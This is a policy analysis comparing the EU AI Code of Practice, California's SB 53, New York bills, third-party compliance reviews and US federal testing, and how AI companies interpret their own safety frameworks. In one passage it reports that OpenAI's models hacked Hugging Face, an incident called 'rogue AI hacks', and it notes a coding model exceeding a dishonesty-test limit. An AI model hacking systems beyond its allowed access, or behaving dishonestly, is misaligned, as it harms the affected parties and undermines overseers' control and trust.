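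The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the European Commission published that August. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does, so refusing the Code gained it less than refusing a purely voluntary pledge would have.

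| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Describes ten topics | Describes the same ten "in detail" | Must be "state-of-the-art" and cover four named risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
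| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who sets thresholds and safeguards | The company | The company | The company, which must report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office |

A company with revenue of $20 billion risks penalties of up to $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The Code is also the only one of the three that sets a standard of quality. It defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. If one company develops a better safeguard, the others may have to catch up. But the standard can also fall if the industry does less. If every company stops running trials with human participants, a signatory can more easily argue that the state of the art no longer includes them.

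### How the rules treat other companies' models

The main comparison in the EU Code lets a signatory do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. For instance, the signatory can skip the outside evaluators and the six-monthly updates to its safety report. Unlike in a competitor clause, the reference will usually be one of the company's own models, because the signatory has to know the reference model's abilities and safeguards well, and rivals keep many of those details secret.

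The Code's rules on theft do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is reasonable, since few thieves would steal a model when they could get a better one free, but it makes the required protection depend on whoever releases the best open-weight model. Suppose a company guards a model that scores 80 on some measure of ability, and the best open-weight model scores 70. If another developer releases the weights of a model that scores 85, the Code no longer requires the company to protect its own. A model could also be less capable in general but better at biology, so a signatory has some room to decide what "less capable" means.

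SB 53 has a stricter baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same help. It may still set its own thresholds with rivals in mind. It could also argue that information is publicly available once people have posted a chatbot's answers on ordinary websites.

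### Has the duty to comply stopped loose readings?

A week after xAI published its final framework in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the MASK test of dishonesty, above the framework's 50% limit. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. No law then required xAI to follow its framework. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to decide whether the framework allowed this exception.

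The law had been in force for six weeks when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update materially improves performance. Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests applied. It later added that it had done more tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been using the newer model. If so, the public had access to a new frontier model for seven days without a published safety report.

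OpenAI has faced two complaints under SB 53. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law at least three more times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published that May to meet legal requirements, set out risk tiers from one to three. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had published results under its older Preparedness Framework.

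This may not matter much for biological weapons, because the two documents define dangerous ability in almost the same words and a reader can translate between them. It is harder to defend for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no matching assessment. OpenAI left itself some room in the newer document, where it estimates risks in tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of whatever tests it carries out under its legal framework, so OpenAI would need to show that it published one. If a court found three violations, the fines would total at most $3 million.

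No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, state officials concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most reportable incidents under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm before passing the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said that the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill.

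OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI was already having to improve its own controls, and a stricter law would make its rivals bear similar costs.

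*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends the law as a way of gathering evidence. Companies know the technology best, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. By that standard, the disputes are partly a success, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a document that OpenAI had to publish. But so far, critics have done most of the visible checking, and neither Google nor OpenAI has given up the reading that suited it.

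### Do companies promise less when promises bind them?

Suppose a company's framework promises safeguards worth 8 out of 10, but the company delivers 6. A law that penalizes the gap gives the company a reason either to improve its safeguards to 8 or to cut its promise to 6, which is cheaper. It might cut the promise to 5 to leave a margin of error. The large platforms did something similar when they shortened their lists of commitments before the EU's disinformation code came under legal audit.

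Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". It published one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the scaling policy because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Gallagher fears that if the company with the best reputation for safety responds to the law by promising as little as possible, other companies will do the same.

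OpenAI's document came about five months later, which is consistent with imitation. But even without a rival's example, a company's lawyers would have reason to advise against putting ambitious promises into a binding document. OpenAI designed its framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and left practices that go further to the Preparedness Framework.

The two OpenAI documents differ less than this suggests. The legal one uses the same 2021 baseline for help with biological weapons, and in it OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also covers loss of control and manipulation, which are both among the EU Code's four named risks. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The law thus made OpenAI's promises broader in scope, but the document is loose in other ways. It has no finished tiers for manipulation, does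 not list the safeguards each tier requires, and says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. It also leaves out the promise to have safeguards in place during the development of a "Critical" model.

SB 53 is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because that promise was in the scaling policy, which Anthropic had already kept separate from its legal obligations. Having two documents may even protect the stronger one, since a company can set ambitious goals in it without risking a fine each time it misses one. The law still applies to the voluntary document in part, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that said it was following its voluntary framework while ignoring it could face a penalty, unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

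METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much companies could promise under these rules. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company using it would run light tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, and fully reassess its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company would also define at least one tier of risk beyond its models' current abilities and give outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards.

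The template is weakest on thresholds and safeguards. METR gives examples but notes that the Code does not prescribe them and that the suggested safeguards might not be sufficient. METR does not consider the template state-of-the-art or think it reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not recommend it if the law did not require such a document. A company could copy most of the template and appear to meet its legal obligations while METR considered its models too dangerous. Copying the template might not satisfy the Code either, since the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework.

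Whether such a template raises or lowers standards depends on who uses it. Mistral signed the Code but had published no framework by December 2025, so adopting the template would be a large improvement. Anthropic or OpenAI might lower their standards by replacing a detailed framework with it. Most companies' frameworks score badly, so wide use would probably raise the average while making it easier for the leaders to justify weaker frameworks.

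Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argues that a law without detailed standards is better because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to keep up. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. He points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), introduced on 15 May 2026, would move partly in that direction. It would give the state's new office until July 2028 to set minimum standards for frameworks, and the office would review them every year. Companies could still reduce what they promise, but not below the minimum.

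### What an outside reviewer can check

SB 53 asks companies to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risk.

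A company might promise to test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. Structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies, would show that someone is responsible for the tests. Procedural information would include the test report, whose date the reviewer could compare with the release date. For operational information, interviews with staff could reveal that managers had approved the release before the report was finished. Technical access would let the reviewer check that the systems monitoring the model work as described. A company that shows its reviewer only structural information could pass a review without having done the tests.

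Even a reviewer with full access may not be able to tell whether the company kept its word. If the company promised "appropriate" tests, the reviewer first has to decide what counts as appropriate. Homewood and colleagues warn that promises vague enough to cover almost any behaviour can turn a review into box-ticking. They suggest translating the framework into a list of specific controls before the review begins, and replacing optional wording with conditions, so that "we may consult experts" becomes a rule about when the company must consult them. It would also help if the reviewer listed the promises that are too vague to check, because the company would then have to clarify them or be seen to leave them vague.

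The company pays its auditors, and small firms that depend on one large client are under the most pressure to be lenient. A well-known accounting firm has more reputation to lose, but the large firms know little about frontier AI, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one with a specialist such as METR. Company staff may hide problems from reviewers because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a successful release. Reviewers are also a security risk. Someone who found a weakness in Capital One's systems during a security review later used it to get at the bank's data.

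A reliable review could also help a company with a competitor clause judge its rivals' safeguards. But a compliance review would show only whether a rival had followed its own framework, which might be weak.

### Anthropic's reviewers and the accord's auditors

Anthropic's policy includes two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the policy says this check will not cover "substantive outcomes". A separate external review of Anthropic's risk reports comes closer to judging adequacy. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report, assess the strength of its reasoning, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic will ask them to publish their findings and can't restrict what they publish, except for confidential information.

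The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), another bill introduced on 15 May, would require a yearly compliance review. The table compares these arrangements with the auditor layer of the 2026 White House accord.

| | What the reviewer judges | When | Independence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Reasoning, level of risk and redactions | When a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | No financial interest in Anthropic; the Trust approves the choice | The reviewer's own report, unless the Trust asked for a private review |
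| Anthropic's procedural review | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | About once a year | The policy sets no specific rules | No duty to publish |
| Accord's auditor | Whether the company's controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | No agreed rules | No duty to publish |
| New York's S. 10373 (a bill) | Whether the company followed its framework, and where the framework is too vague | Every year | Pay can't depend on the result; only state-accredited reviewers from 2029 | A summary within 60 days |

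Anthropic's external review is the most thorough of the four but applies in the fewest cases. The bar for a highly capable model is very high, and Anthropic's officers and the Trust decide whether redactions are heavy enough to trigger a review. The accord covers six companies and takes effect sooner, but its audits will probably be closer to compliance reviews because each company sets its own standards for the controls. Only the New York bill would pay reviewers to point out vague promises, but the state could not make a company fix them unless it also passed minimum standards.

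### Federal tests that nobody can compare

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either condition and seems to leave out open-weight models.

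The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so participation is formally voluntary. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that companies take part because resisting would be worse for them. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which must have made that explanation seem plausible.

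Secret testing could make individual models safer, because government testers may find a flaw that the company missed. But it gives customers and rivals no way to compare companies. Suppose one company's model passes within days, another's passes after the testers find a serious weakness, and a third company never submits its model. If the government publishes nothing, the first two can advertise that they completed the review, and the third can stay silent. The testing therefore does little to reward the company that took more care.

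According to press reports that De Mooy cites, shortly after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders lost a source of test results that was independent of the companies.

De Mooy accepts that the government should keep some technical details of the tests secret, but proposes publishing much of the rest, including the abilities that trigger a review, how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength and computer performance but classified methods of assessment. The nuclear industry's inspectors also keep their grades private, but show them to every chief executive and to the insurer. Nothing made public suggests that AI companies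 will see one another's results.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies.

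The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which has bipartisan support, contains no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep much of their freedom to define their own. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company could still write a weak framework, but an official would have to be satisfied that the model was safe enough.

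The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would remove much of the reason to promise less, because a company would owe compensation for harm its model caused whether or not it had promised to prevent it. Most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

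The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but Congress could do so. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so such a law could end the duty of large developers in California to follow their own frameworks.
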